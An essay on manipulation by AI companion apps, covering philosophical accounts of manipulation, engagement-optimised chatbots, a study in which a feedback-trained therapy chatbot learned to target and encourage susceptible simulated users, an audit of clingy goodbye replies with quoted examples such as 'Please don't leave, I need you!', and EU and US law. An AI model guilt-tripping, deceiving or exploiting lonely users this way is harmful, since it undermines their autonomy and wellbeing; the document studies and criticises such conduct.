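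Nagging and emotional blackmail work by making it unpleasant to refuse, often without any trick. Some philosophers have therefore described manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. In an early book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor would be upset if he refused. The patient could say no, but nobody has convinced him that the drug is a good idea.

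Pressure cannot explain all manipulation, because a salesman can manipulate customers by exaggerating a product's benefits without pressuring them. Most philosophers who write about pressure treat it as only one form of manipulation. Some pressure also seems reasonable. A man who refuses to lend his sister more money until she stops gambling puts pressure on her, but he is entitled to decide what to do with his money. Noggle has since tried to explain both trickery and pressure with one theory, in which both work by causing a mistake. People who give in to manipulative pressure make the mistake of acting against their own better judgement.

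On Klenk's own account, someone acts manipulatively if they try to make another person do, think or feel something, and choose their method without caring whether it shows that person a reason to do so. In an example from Moti Gorin, a politician gives voters sound arguments only because she expects those arguments to win her the election. She would happily have used bad ones, so on Klenk's account she is manipulative.

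Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, judges whether software is manipulative by asking what explains its choice of method. A video service that recommends whatever will keep people watching does not choose videos in order to show them good reasons to watch, so it can be manipulative even if nobody intended to mislead its users.

The main difficulty is that this account is so broad. It counts parents as manipulative when they sing a silly song to get a toddler to brush her teeth, because they are not trying to show her why brushing matters. Klenk accepts this and suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. He also acknowledges the risk of counting too many AI systems as manipulative. His account is the easiest to apply to AI, but it makes "manipulative" a much weaker criticism, because someone must still explain what is wrong with the manipulation in a particular case.

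Some philosophers doubt that any single definition of manipulation will work. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting weaknesses and lacking transparency, which a case can have to varying degrees. Barnhill suggests that agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying the feature that worries people and asking whether it is really a problem. That approach seems the most useful for AI companions.

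### Four axes for AI systems

Most of these accounts were written with human manipulators in mind. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) adapts them to AI by describing four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

A system has an incentive to influence users if doing so increases its reward, the score that its training tries to raise. Researchers can look for such incentives by drawing a diagram of causes and effects and checking whether any path from the system's actions to its reward runs through the user's state of mind. For example, if a companion is trained to bring people back, a needy message might make a user feel responsible and visit again. Such a path shows only that manipulation would increase the reward, and the system might never learn to use it. A chatbot can also manipulate people without this incentive if it has learned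 to imitate manipulative dialogue from novels or the internet.

In this framework, a system has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective, even if it is not conscious. This separates a systematic pattern from an occasional accident. One possible test is to change which tactics work and see whether the system adapts. If guilt stopped bringing users back and the companion switched to flattery after further training, it had probably been using guilt to bring them back. Carroll and colleagues say that researchers have no agreed way to measure intent, but they hold designers responsible for their systems regardless.

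Covertness is the degree to which users are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It is hard to measure by asking them, since they may be mistaken and the question may give them the idea. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires covertness. In their view, influence that people know about and accept is persuasion, and influence that they know about but do not accept is coercion. Janice's case fits neither description. She does not welcome her father's guilt trip, but he has not coerced her, because she could still get on the plane.

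Whether an influence harms a user depends on what would have happened without it. A lonely man's evening with a clingy AI companion may be worse than an evening with friends but better than one spent drinking alone. Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish harmful outcomes from a harmful process. In their view, manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to bypass their ability to decide for themselves.

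### Can a companion manipulate people without anyone intending it?

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) is a company's account of how it selected chatbot replies for engagement. Its app, Chai, offers chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. For each message, a language model generated several possible replies, and the app sent the one that a second model scored highest. The second model was trained on past conversations to predict which replies were likely to keep users talking. In some versions, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it. This method lengthened conversations by up to 70% and raised user retention by more than 30%.

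If a user tells a companion app that she may visit her sister at the weekend, the app could reply "That sounds lovely" or "Don't forget about me while you're there". If users answer the clingy reply more often, the scoring model will learn to score it higher, and the app will send more replies like it, even if nobody at the company decided to make users feel guilty about seeing their families.

The argument that such a system manipulates people has four premises:

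1. A company trains a companion, or selects its replies, to keep users talking and bring them back.
2. Some replies do this by exploiting users' feelings or weaknesses, without giving them a good reason to stay.
3. The training or selection makes these replies more common.
4. A system that reliably influences people in this way manipulates them, whether or not anyone intended it to.

If all four are true, the companion manipulates some of its users.

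The first premise is true of Chai in 2023 but may not be true of every companion. A company can also reward accuracy, safety or users' later judgement of whether a conversation was worthwhile. Outsiders usually cannot see how a company balances these aims, so they should not assume engagement always comes first.

The second premise requires only that some replies keep people talking for reasons other than enjoyment. Enjoyment probably explains why many replies work, since a funny companion will also hold people's attention, and Irvine and colleagues assume this explanation when they use conversation length as a sign of quality. But in the trial by Kirk and colleagues, some users became sadder at parting from the AI while liking it less, and the HBS AI Institute describes experiments in which manipulative farewells kept people chatting out of curiosity and anger, not enjoyment.

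*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) provides evidence that a system can discover exploitative replies and use them despite safety training, both of which critics of the third premise might doubt. The researchers further trained a safety-trained language model to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, the users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Within a few rounds, the chatbot learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to target them and to behave properly with everyone else.

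This experiment shows that the process can happen, but not how often it happens in real products. The researchers chose situations where they expected trouble, and another language model played the users. The descriptions of susceptible users also hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and such traits would be harder to detect in real life. Still, the obvious remedies were unreliable. Using another AI to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler forms of manipulation.

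The fourth premise is the most philosophical. Noggle's account of manipulation and that of Susser and colleagues both require an intention. Klenk's does not, although it may seem odd to speak of manipulation without one. On Klenk's account, it is enough that the companion sends a clingy reply because similar replies have affected people in the past. A current that carries a swimmer out to sea does not manipulate him, because its effect on swimmers is not why it flows in that direction.

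A company may also be innocent only at first. If its staff learn that users are coming back out of guilt and decide not to change the system, they have knowingly chosen to keep that effect.

The argument is persuasive when a company optimises a companion for engagement without checking why people stay. Those who reject the fourth premise can still object to such products, since users who are made to feel guilty are no better off if the company did not intend it.

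### Five test cases

The accounts can be compared on five cases. The first companion gives a plain break reminder after an hour of chatting. The second greets a user who has been away for three days with "I missed you" because this greeting brings people back. The third suggests therapy and mentions the symptoms the user has described. The fourth plays a jealous lover for an adult who asked for one. The fifth offers a paid subscription when software detects that the user is lonely, without explaining the timing.

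| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder | No | No | No | No | No |
| "I missed you" | Partly | No | Yes, if the user believes it | Slightly | Yes |
| Suggesting therapy | No | No | No | No | No |
| Agreed role-play | No | No | No | Only within the story | Yes, but permissible |
| Offer timed to loneliness | Yes | Partly | Probably | Possibly | Yes |

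The break reminder is not manipulative on any account of manipulation. It tells users something true and relevant and leaves the choice to them. That would change if the app secretly made its replies slower and duller after an hour to bore users. This might help them sleep, but it would be hidden and would not show them any reason to stop. Telling users about the slowdown and letting them switch it off would avoid most of the problem. Asking for their consent first would be even better, since many people would gladly choose a limit in advance.

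When a user returns after three days and an AI companion says "I missed you", it is hard to judge whether the greeting is manipulative. As far as most researchers can tell, the companion did not miss the user. A user who believes it did has formed a false belief and may also feel guilty without good reason. If the user understands the greeting as a pleasant fiction, it is not deceptive and may only cheer them up. A greeting such as "Where were you? I was so lonely" puts much more pressure on the user.

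A notice that the companion is an AI would correct the false belief, but it might not remove the guilt. Namvarpour and colleagues found that some users felt guilt and obligation towards companions they knew were artificial. Klenk describes a similar case, in which a Twitter user knows that radical accounts are trying to make her angry but gets angry anyway. The greeting may make a lonely person happy, which counts in its favour, but "Welcome back. How did the interview go?" could provide much of the same benefit.

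When a companion suggests therapy and explains why, it is using rational persuasion. It can also express concern, if the concern is proportionate to the symptoms. But telling the user, "If you cared about me, you would see someone," is a guilt trip, and the user's feelings about the companion are not a good reason to get treatment.

Many people would excuse an AI companion for guilt-tripping a user into therapy, because therapy might help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a man manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He may be right to do so, but it would still have been better to help her without manipulation. Similarly, the benefit of therapy might justify the companion's guilt trip in an emergency, but it would still be manipulation. If the company earns a fee for each referral, disclosure matters because the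 fee gives the user a reason to doubt the recommendation.

Consent makes the biggest difference in romantic role-play. Someone who asks for a jealous character wants it to play on their emotions, as a theatre audience does. The character's declaration of love does not deceive a user who knows it is part of a story. On Klenk's account, the declaration might still be manipulative, because the system chooses its words to create a mood rather than to reveal reasons, but he could readily call it permissible.

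A user who agrees to a role-play consents to the story, but not to everything the character might do. If a character playing a jealous lover demands a gift that costs real money, the user faces a decision outside the fiction, and has not consented to a sales technique by agreeing to the romance. Consent is also weaker if the user can no longer tell that the character is fictional, as can happen in psychosis. The user must also be able to withdraw consent without having to argue with the character first.

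The subscription offer is the clearest case of manipulation. It has all three marks of emotional manipulation listed in *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026): the companion appears to offer comfort while pursuing a sale, exploits a vulnerability, and times the offer to the individual user.

A lonely user who is offered a subscription at one in the morning may want company so badly that they hardly consider what it will cost over a year. If the company believes the subscription is worth the money to this user, it could make the same offer the next afternoon. A defender of the offer might reply that good businesses often sell people things when they need them, as umbrella sellers do when it rains. But the umbrella buyer can see the rain and knows why the seller is there. Rain also makes an umbrella more useful without making the buyer worse at judging its price.

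Consent through a line in the terms of service would be a weak defence for offering a subscription when a user seems lonely, because few users would expect the terms to permit this. The company could disclose its reasons by adding, "We are showing you this because you seem lonely." Many users would probably find that disturbing, which suggests that the offer depends partly on secrecy. However, disclosure might not protect everyone. Klenk imagines a woman approaching her thirtieth birthday who sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but they still make her doubt her decision not to have children. If the subscription eases the user's loneliness, the company has done less harm, but it has still taken advantage of a bad moment to make the sale.

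More detailed disclosure can work well in some conditions. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) asked 488 people to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Some used an interface that highlighted manipulative wording, explained the tactic and named the incentive behind it. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's aim than those of people without the interface.

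This is good evidence that a specific explanation at the right time can help people resist manipulation, but weaker evidence that a general notice at the start of a chat would. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which disclosure had little effect or backfired, for example by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. Their participants also had no long relationship with the chatbot, and someone who loves a companion may be less willing to believe a warning about it.

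### Questions to ask about a companion's behaviour

Designers and reviewers can examine a product without first settling the definition of manipulation. Together, the accounts of manipulation support asking several practical questions, though they differ on how much some of the answers matter.

- Why did the system choose this message, and why now? If the answer is only that it brings users back, someone should find out whether it also gives them a good reason to come back. On Klenk's account the answer can settle whether the message is manipulative. On an objective version of the trickery account, a true and relevant message is acceptable whatever explains the choice.
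- Would users object if they knew how the message worked? An objection is strong evidence that something is wrong. The absence of one is less reassuring, since an open guilt trip can succeed with someone who has come to accept such treatment.
- Does the message create a false belief, or a feeling that does not suit the facts or the decision? Noggle would judge this by the influencer's own beliefs, while others would use an objective standard. Reviewers will usually have to use an objective standard, because they cannot look up what a chatbot sincerely believes.
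- What does it cost the user to say no? Guilt, a sulking character and the threat of lost affection are costs, just as a cancellation fee is. The accounts do not agree on when such pressure becomes manipulative.
- Does the message work mainly because the user is lonely, ill, young or exhausted? One way to check is to ask whether the same person would make the same choice after a good night's sleep.
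- What exactly did the user agree to, and how easily can they stop? Consent to a love story does not cover a sales pitch, and consent that someone obtained by manipulation is not a good defence.

The hardest cases involve sincere people. A design team might honestly believe that lonely users need a companion that begs them to stay, and some users might then begin to feel guilty about going out. On Noggle's original account, the designers are not manipulators, because they think this guilt is good for people. On an objective version of the trickery account, they are, because the guilt is unwarranted. For Klenk, the answer depends on whether they chose the begging to show users a reason to stay, and for Susser and colleagues, it depends on whether the influence was hidden. The designers could stop the begging even if philosophers still disagree about whether it is manipulation.

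## Emotional pressure when users say goodbye

A goodbye is a useful test of whether a companion manipulates people, because the user has just said they want to leave. If they then keep chatting, something in the reply probably changed their mind or got in their way. Julian De Freitas, Zeliha Oğuz-Uğuralp and Ahmet Kaan-Uğuralp studied this moment in three experiments and an audit of six apps. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all. Nearly a quarter of the users they studied on three apps did, and a goodbye was more likely after a longer conversation.

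### What the apps replied

In the audit, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app, and two researchers sorted the replies into six tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of replies with any tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?", followed by a complaint that the two were only beginning to get acquainted | 34% |
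| Emotional neglect | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% |
| Restraint | The companion grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going." | 13% |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The companion carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% |

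The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. PolyBuzz used at least one tactic in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.AI in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, an app designed for mental health and wellness, used none.

The rate was 37.4% across the five apps other than Flourish. The August 2025 working paper's abstract gave 43%, but the counts for each app support the lower figure, and a revised abstract gives 37%. De Freitas's latest summary, in Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), says "over one-third". In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), he said the number was much larger than the team had expected.

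How alarming this is depends partly on how we judge the mildest tactic, which is also the most common. A human host might well say "You're leaving already?" at the door. But even without that category, at least 246 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps, about a quarter, used some other tactic. Under a stricter standard, the count would be higher. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an evaluation of AI assistants, treats even an uncalled-for "Come back anytime" as an engagement hook, though that phrase fits none of the six tactics. The two researchers' almost perfect agreement on which replies to count shows only that they applied their categories consistently.

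The working paper's description of 1,200 "real farewells" is misleading because the apps were real but the users were simulated and had exchanged only a few messages. The audit therefore shows that these tactics can appear almost immediately, but it did not measure how often they appear after months of conversation. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters. If someone had written one of these characters as a possessive lover, a message in which it grabbed the user's arm may have followed from that role.

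### What made people stay

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then send a goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of the first five examples in the table. Participants could then leave by pressing a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The last column below comes from a separate study, in which 1,137 other adults read a goodbye and a reply from a fictional app and rated whether they would consider quitting it.

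| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages (mean) | Further seconds (mean) | Wish to quit the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the neutral reply did. The researchers describe the largest effect as up to 14 times more engagement, a ratio that is so high because people sent almost nothing after the neutral reply. In absolute terms, the fear-of-missing-out line added about three messages and 82 seconds. A delay that short does little harm by itself, but it could matter more to someone who says goodbye at midnight every night. The times also varied enough that some participants must have stayed for several minutes.

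Afterwards, participants rated how curious, angry and guilty they had felt when they read the reply, and how much they had wanted to continue for fun. The researchers then tested whether each line changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling engaged more. Curiosity met both conditions for the fear-of-missing-out line. Anger met them for all five lines, but it predicted only more messages and words, not more time in the chat. People seem to have sent a quick objection, such as "Are you threatening me?", and left. Wanting to continue for fun did not explain any of the effects.

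In a second experiment, with 1,160 US adults, the fear-of-missing-out line raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, while enjoyment stayed at about 57. The line worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. These results weaken the defence that people stay simply because they are enjoying themselves.

However, curiosity accounted for only about 0.3 of an extra message and seven extra seconds in the second experiment, a small part of the effect if the line worked about as well as it had in the first. Politeness may explain some of the rest. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had replied at least once after one of the five lines. About 43% of these people were polite to the companion, and 75% repeated that they were leaving. One told it, "You take care of yourself too." The fear-of-missing-out line also doesn't say what the "one more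 thing" is, so anyone who wants to know has to ask. A reply such as "Sure what is it?" could come from courtesy or curiosity, and the questionnaires did not cover politeness.

The tactics also differ in how much they might drive users away. Restraint raised people's wish to quit by 28 points, emotional neglect by 24 and pressure to respond by 15. Fear of missing out and premature exit made no significant difference. The most effective tactic was therefore also one of the safest for a company to use. De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are "not very good at detecting" this tactic. That is partly right, but readers in the final study did rate it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, even though it did not significantly raise their wish to quit. They were judging a hypothetical app, so nobody knows how many real users would quit.

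### Which tactics are manipulative?

The accounts of manipulation differ most on fear of missing out and restraint. If manipulation is hidden influence, the fear-of-missing-out line may well count, because the user sees the promise but may not realise that the companion is holding something back to keep them in the conversation. The restraint line hides nothing, so it is not manipulative on this account.

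If manipulation is pressure, the verdicts are reversed. Telling users that there is one more thing to say does not make leaving unpleasant. Leaving does become unpleasant when the companion says it needs them, scolds them for not answering or, at least within the story, grabs them. The grabbing resembles coercion, but users can still leave, so the companion cannot enforce the threat. For users who asked for a domineering character, it may just be part of the role-play.

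On the trickery account, a reply is manipulative if it creates a false belief or an unwarranted feeling. Emotional neglect does both if the user takes it seriously, because as far as most researchers can tell, the companion does not need anyone. Premature exit is milder, and a user who hears it as a pleasantry has not been tricked. Pressure to respond is a trick if it makes the user feel they owe the chatbot an answer. Whether an appeal to fear of missing out is a trick depends on what follows. "One more thing" is helpful if it introduces a reminder the user requested to take their medicine, but if the companion has nothing to tell them and makes something up, their curiosity was unwarranted.

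Under Klenk's account, all six tactics, including ignoring the goodbye, could count as manipulation if a system chose them because they keep people chatting and not because they give people a reason to stay. But a model that failed to register the goodbye would not be manipulating anyone. The idea that manipulation bypasses reason is the least helpful here. Most of the people who kept replying said again that they were leaving, so they were still thinking.

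A newer result partly supports the hidden-influence account. According to Harvard VPAL's 2026 summary, curiosity is less likely to keep people in a conversation when they perceive manipulative intent. Noticing the tactic therefore seems to protect people from fear of missing out. It protects them less from cruder messages, since people who are angry at a companion may still spend another minute arguing with it.

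Emotional neglect replies, such as "I need you", are the strongest candidates for manipulation because they combine a false impression with pressure, and users have little to gain from either. Secrecy is a poor test for replies to a goodbye, because a company that avoided only hidden influence would have to give up "one more thing" but could keep "I need you".

### Goodbyes in real relationships

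Guilt did not explain why participants stayed with Jessie, but they had known her for only 15 minutes. The researchers had expected this result, because people tend to feel guilty towards those they are already close to. The experiment therefore probably provides little evidence about how emotional neglect affects someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam because she no longer needed its support. She said the companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". Another woman wanted to leave a possessive companion on Character.AI, and it threatened to kill itself. She knew it was not a person, but the threat left her afraid to try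 another AI relationship.

These accounts suggest that guilt and fear can matter once a bond exists. They cannot show how often this happens, because the sample was small and included people who had already posted about their relationships online. A companion can plead with users to stay even when they are leaving only temporarily. One user quoted by Namvarpour and colleagues described a character that acted upset whenever they said they would be away. Reminding users that the companion is artificial may not help much. Michal Luria, who studies chatbot design at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to an AI but still respond to it socially.

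Apps that charge for messages beyond a free allowance can also profit from angry replies, even when the user does not enjoy the quarrel. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that her companion would block her during arguments and she would have to win him back. She used up her free messages much faster when they argued, and then had to pay for more.

Some companions also resist when users say they are leaving for good. Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Games with My Heart*, told companions on five apps that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion begged them not to go and said it would miss them deeply. Linky's and Replika's asked why. HiWaifu's sent a slightly reproachful message but walked away, and Paradot's sent only a picture of a blank face. These responses show what the apps can do, but one message per app is too few to establish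 what they usually do.

### Did companies design these replies?

Nobody has shown that the companies wrote these lines or instructed their models to use them. A clingy response to a goodbye could come from a developer's instructions, training that rewards long conversations, romantic fiction in the training data, or a user. Another user created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book. Some of this behavior may come from the underlying model, since dark patterns also appear outside companion apps. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a benchmark that found them in roughly half of conversations across 14 models.

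The results for Chai also complicate the idea that optimising for engagement produces clingy goodbyes. Irvine and colleagues described in 2023 how Chai selected replies that kept users talking, yet in the audit it used such tactics least often of the five apps that used any. Chai may have changed its method since then, or the replies that best sustain a conversation may be mostly funny or interesting, with begging adding little.

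A designer's intent matters more for assigning blame than for deciding whether a product needs fixing. Rauh and colleagues use a definition of dark patterns that includes any interface benefiting the designer at the expense of the user's welfare, whatever the designer intended.

Flourish is the best evidence that a company can use a language model to build a friendly companion that doesn't pressure users to stay when they say goodbye. None of its 200 replies contained such pressure, so its true rate under the same conditions is probably below about 1.5%.

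The researchers attribute the difference to Flourish's focus on well-being, which is plausible but hard to establish from one app that may also differ from the others in its underlying model, instructions and characters. They tested Flourish and Chai, the two apps with the lowest rates, through a direct software connection, and the ordinary apps might reply differently. Flourish could also pressure users in ways the audit did not look for, such as notifications the next morning. A polite goodbye also does not show that the app improves anyone's mental health or that it could keep enough customers to stay in business.

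A company such as PolyBuzz could settle much of this with an experiment. It could have its companions accept goodbyes from a randomly chosen half of its users, change nothing else, and compare whether users in each half come back the next day and how they feel about it.

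## How the law treats manipulation and emotional dependence

An AI companion that answers a goodbye with "Please don't leave, I need you!" is manipulative on several philosophical accounts, but that does not make it illegal. Lawmakers have mostly addressed problems that are easier to regulate, such as chatbots that pass for human or have no plan for responding to suicidal users. The European Union bans some manipulation, but only where significant harm is likely. Rules about emotional dependence are newer, and the clearest come from China and Washington State.

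### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act contains two relevant bans, both in force since February 2025. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. An authority has to prove every element of a ban. The last column of the table applies these elements to a companion that begs a user to stay whenever she says goodnight.

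| Element | Manipulation ban, 5(1)(a) | Vulnerability ban, 5(1)(b) | The begging companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means | A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Probably manipulative; exploits a listed vulnerability only in some users |
| Effect | Material distortion of behaviour that appreciably impairs an informed decision | Material distortion of behaviour | Doubtful for most adults, more likely for a child |
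| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same | Unlikely from one goodbye, possible after months |

According to the European Commission's guidelines on the bans, a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative even if nobody meant to manipulate the user. A system can fall under the ban if it learned to beg from its training data, or because begging earned good feedback. The company has a better defence if the behaviour was incidental and the company had taken suitable precautions. The ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist, so it can apply to an open guilt trip.

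It is harder to show that begging distorts behaviour enough. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, an "I need you" reply kept people an average of only 26 seconds longer than a neutral one. The begging clearly changed their behaviour, but such a short delay is weak evidence that it substantially impaired their judgement. Authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react, but they can consider a specific individual when the manipulation is personalised, as it often is with a companion that remembers what upsets its user.

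The biggest obstacle is showing significant harm. An extra 26 seconds every night adds up to less than three hours a year. An authority would need evidence of something worse, such as lost sleep or deepening depression, and a plausible link between that harm and the begging. The harm need not have happened yet, and the Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly. One of its examples of harmful manipulation is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and encourages addiction-like behaviour. It also gives an example that falls outside the bans, a humanlike companion designed to be more engaging but unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. Most real products probably fall between these two examples.

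The vulnerability ban is easier to apply to children, because it doesn't require proof that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission gives the example of a system that simulates emotion to foster unhealthy attachment in children and keep them engaged. The ban protects adults less. Loneliness doesn't count as a social or economic situation, because anyone can be lonely, so a lonely 40-year-old would usually have to rely on the manipulation ban.

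Parliament's 2023 version of the Act, as quoted by Franklin and colleagues, would also have protected people from systems that exploit their known or predicted personality traits, which might have included a fear of abandonment. The final Act leaves those traits out. Franklin and colleagues also wanted the law to cover changes in people's preferences, but the final text refers only to behaviour. If a companion gradually led a user to prefer it to her friends, an authority might struggle to act until her behaviour changed, for example if she started turning down invitations.

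Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly. Consumer law may therefore be more useful against ordinary clingy behavior by AI companions. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to change an average consumer's commercial decisions, and it does not require significant harm. It applies more clearly to a companion that pressures a user to renew her subscription than to one that only pressures her to keep chatting.

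All of these laws are difficult to enforce. Goutbeek (2026), in *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, points out that the harms occur in private conversations and affect users unevenly. He proposes independent assessments of companion design, modelled on Europe's crash-test ratings for cars. The EU's Digital Services Act could also help, because it requires the largest services to assess and reduce the risks they create. According to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026), ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot on the EU's list of these services in August 2026. Small companion apps are unlikely to be added to that list.

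### Emotion recognition and the duty to disclose

The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, so the ban does not cover a companion that detects its user's mood at home. The Act classes other emotion recognition systems as high-risk, but its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it. The law firm Covington distinguishes this duty from the general duty to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot.

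These rules leave a large gap for companions. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A companion that infers sadness from typed words falls outside this definition, even if it uses the inference to time a sales pitch. The manipulation ban could still apply. The Commission considers it manipulation to secretly read consumers' emotions in order to offer them higher prices at a weak moment, though the ban would again require significant harm.

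Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. In separate guidelines, the European Commission (2026) says the exception applies only when there is almost no doubt that the chatbot is an AI. One prominent notice is usually enough, but companions are likely to need periodic reminders because users may become attached. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough. A chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI when a user asks or seems confused about it. This may help more than a banner because it should stop a character from insisting that it is human to someone who sincerely wants to know.

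### A European proposal on dependence

Negreiro and Anaç (2026), of the European Parliament's research service, noted in May that the EU had no legal framework specific to AI companions. In September the Commission proposed one for minors as part of the KIDS Act, which is not yet law. *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* (Roeingh, 2026) explains that Article 14 would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would cover general chatbots as well as dedicated companions.

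Roeingh doubts that providers can tell where attachment becomes dependence. A child may return to the same companion and confide in it without obvious harm, and the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. He thinks a bot comes closer to fostering dependence if it acts upset when the child leaves or pulls the child away from other people. Regulators could make the rule much clearer by listing behaviours like these.

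The proposal would also, by default, bar chatbots from reusing what a minor said in earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. The exception matters because a chatbot without access to a minor's earlier mention of suicidal thoughts may miss a continuing danger. The restriction's effect on attachment is uncertain, since memory did not make the AI measurably more likeable to adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Children, and users with much longer histories, may respond differently.

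### What US states require

California's SB 243, New York's law on AI companions and Illinois's law on AI therapy all date from 2025, but they address different problems.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | January 2026 | November 2025 | August 2025 |
| Disclosure that it is an AI | If a reasonable person would otherwise be misled; always for known minors | To every user at the start, at most once a day, and every three hours of continued use | No general rule for chatbots |
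| Crisis protocol | Required, and published online | Required | None |
| Extra protection for minors | Break reminders every three hours; limits on sexual content | None | None |
| Reporting | Annual, from July 2027 | None | None |
| Licensed professional | Not required | Not required | Required for therapy |
| Enforcement | Injured users can sue | Attorney general | State regulator |

New York's law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship, for example by remembering the user and asking unprompted questions about feelings. California's definition depends more on whether a chatbot can meet someone's social needs, so it seems more likely to cover a general assistant. Neither law forbids a companion from begging a user to stay. In California, it could do this to a 15-year-old for three hours before it had to suggest a break. An early version of SB 243 would have restricted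 rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique slot machines use, but legislators removed that part.

The crisis rules could save lives if they work, but a written protocol is weak evidence of how a chatbot will behave. Saha, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, cite research in which companion chatbots mishandled almost four in five simulated teenage crises and pointed the user to help in only one in ten. California's annual reports will have to include the number of crisis referrals, but that number will be hard to interpret because it could rise when a chatbot gets better at noticing distress or when more of its users are in distress.

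Illinois law bars companies from offering AI therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. A companion can probably keep discussing a user's depression if it calls itself a friend rather than a therapist.

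Two other state laws come closer to regulating manipulation. Utah's HB 452, in force since May 2025, limits advertising by mental health chatbots and bars them from using what a user tells them to decide whether to show an advertisement. This would prohibit showing a user an offer because they said they were lonely, but only in a mental health chatbot. Washington's HB 2225, signed in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires companies to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. The listed techniques include simulating loneliness, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave, and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

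Washington's approach avoids much of the trouble with the EU's ban. A regulator can compare a companion's goodbyes with the list, and doesn't need to prove that a particular message damaged a particular child. But a company can look for techniques that the list leaves out. For example, the "one more thing" line, the most effective tactic in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, expresses no guilt or distress.

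### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about companion chatbots. The agency asked how the companies measure harm to children and teenagers, make money from engagement, and approve characters. The orders are part of a study and do not accuse anyone of breaking the law, though the agency can use what it learns in later cases.

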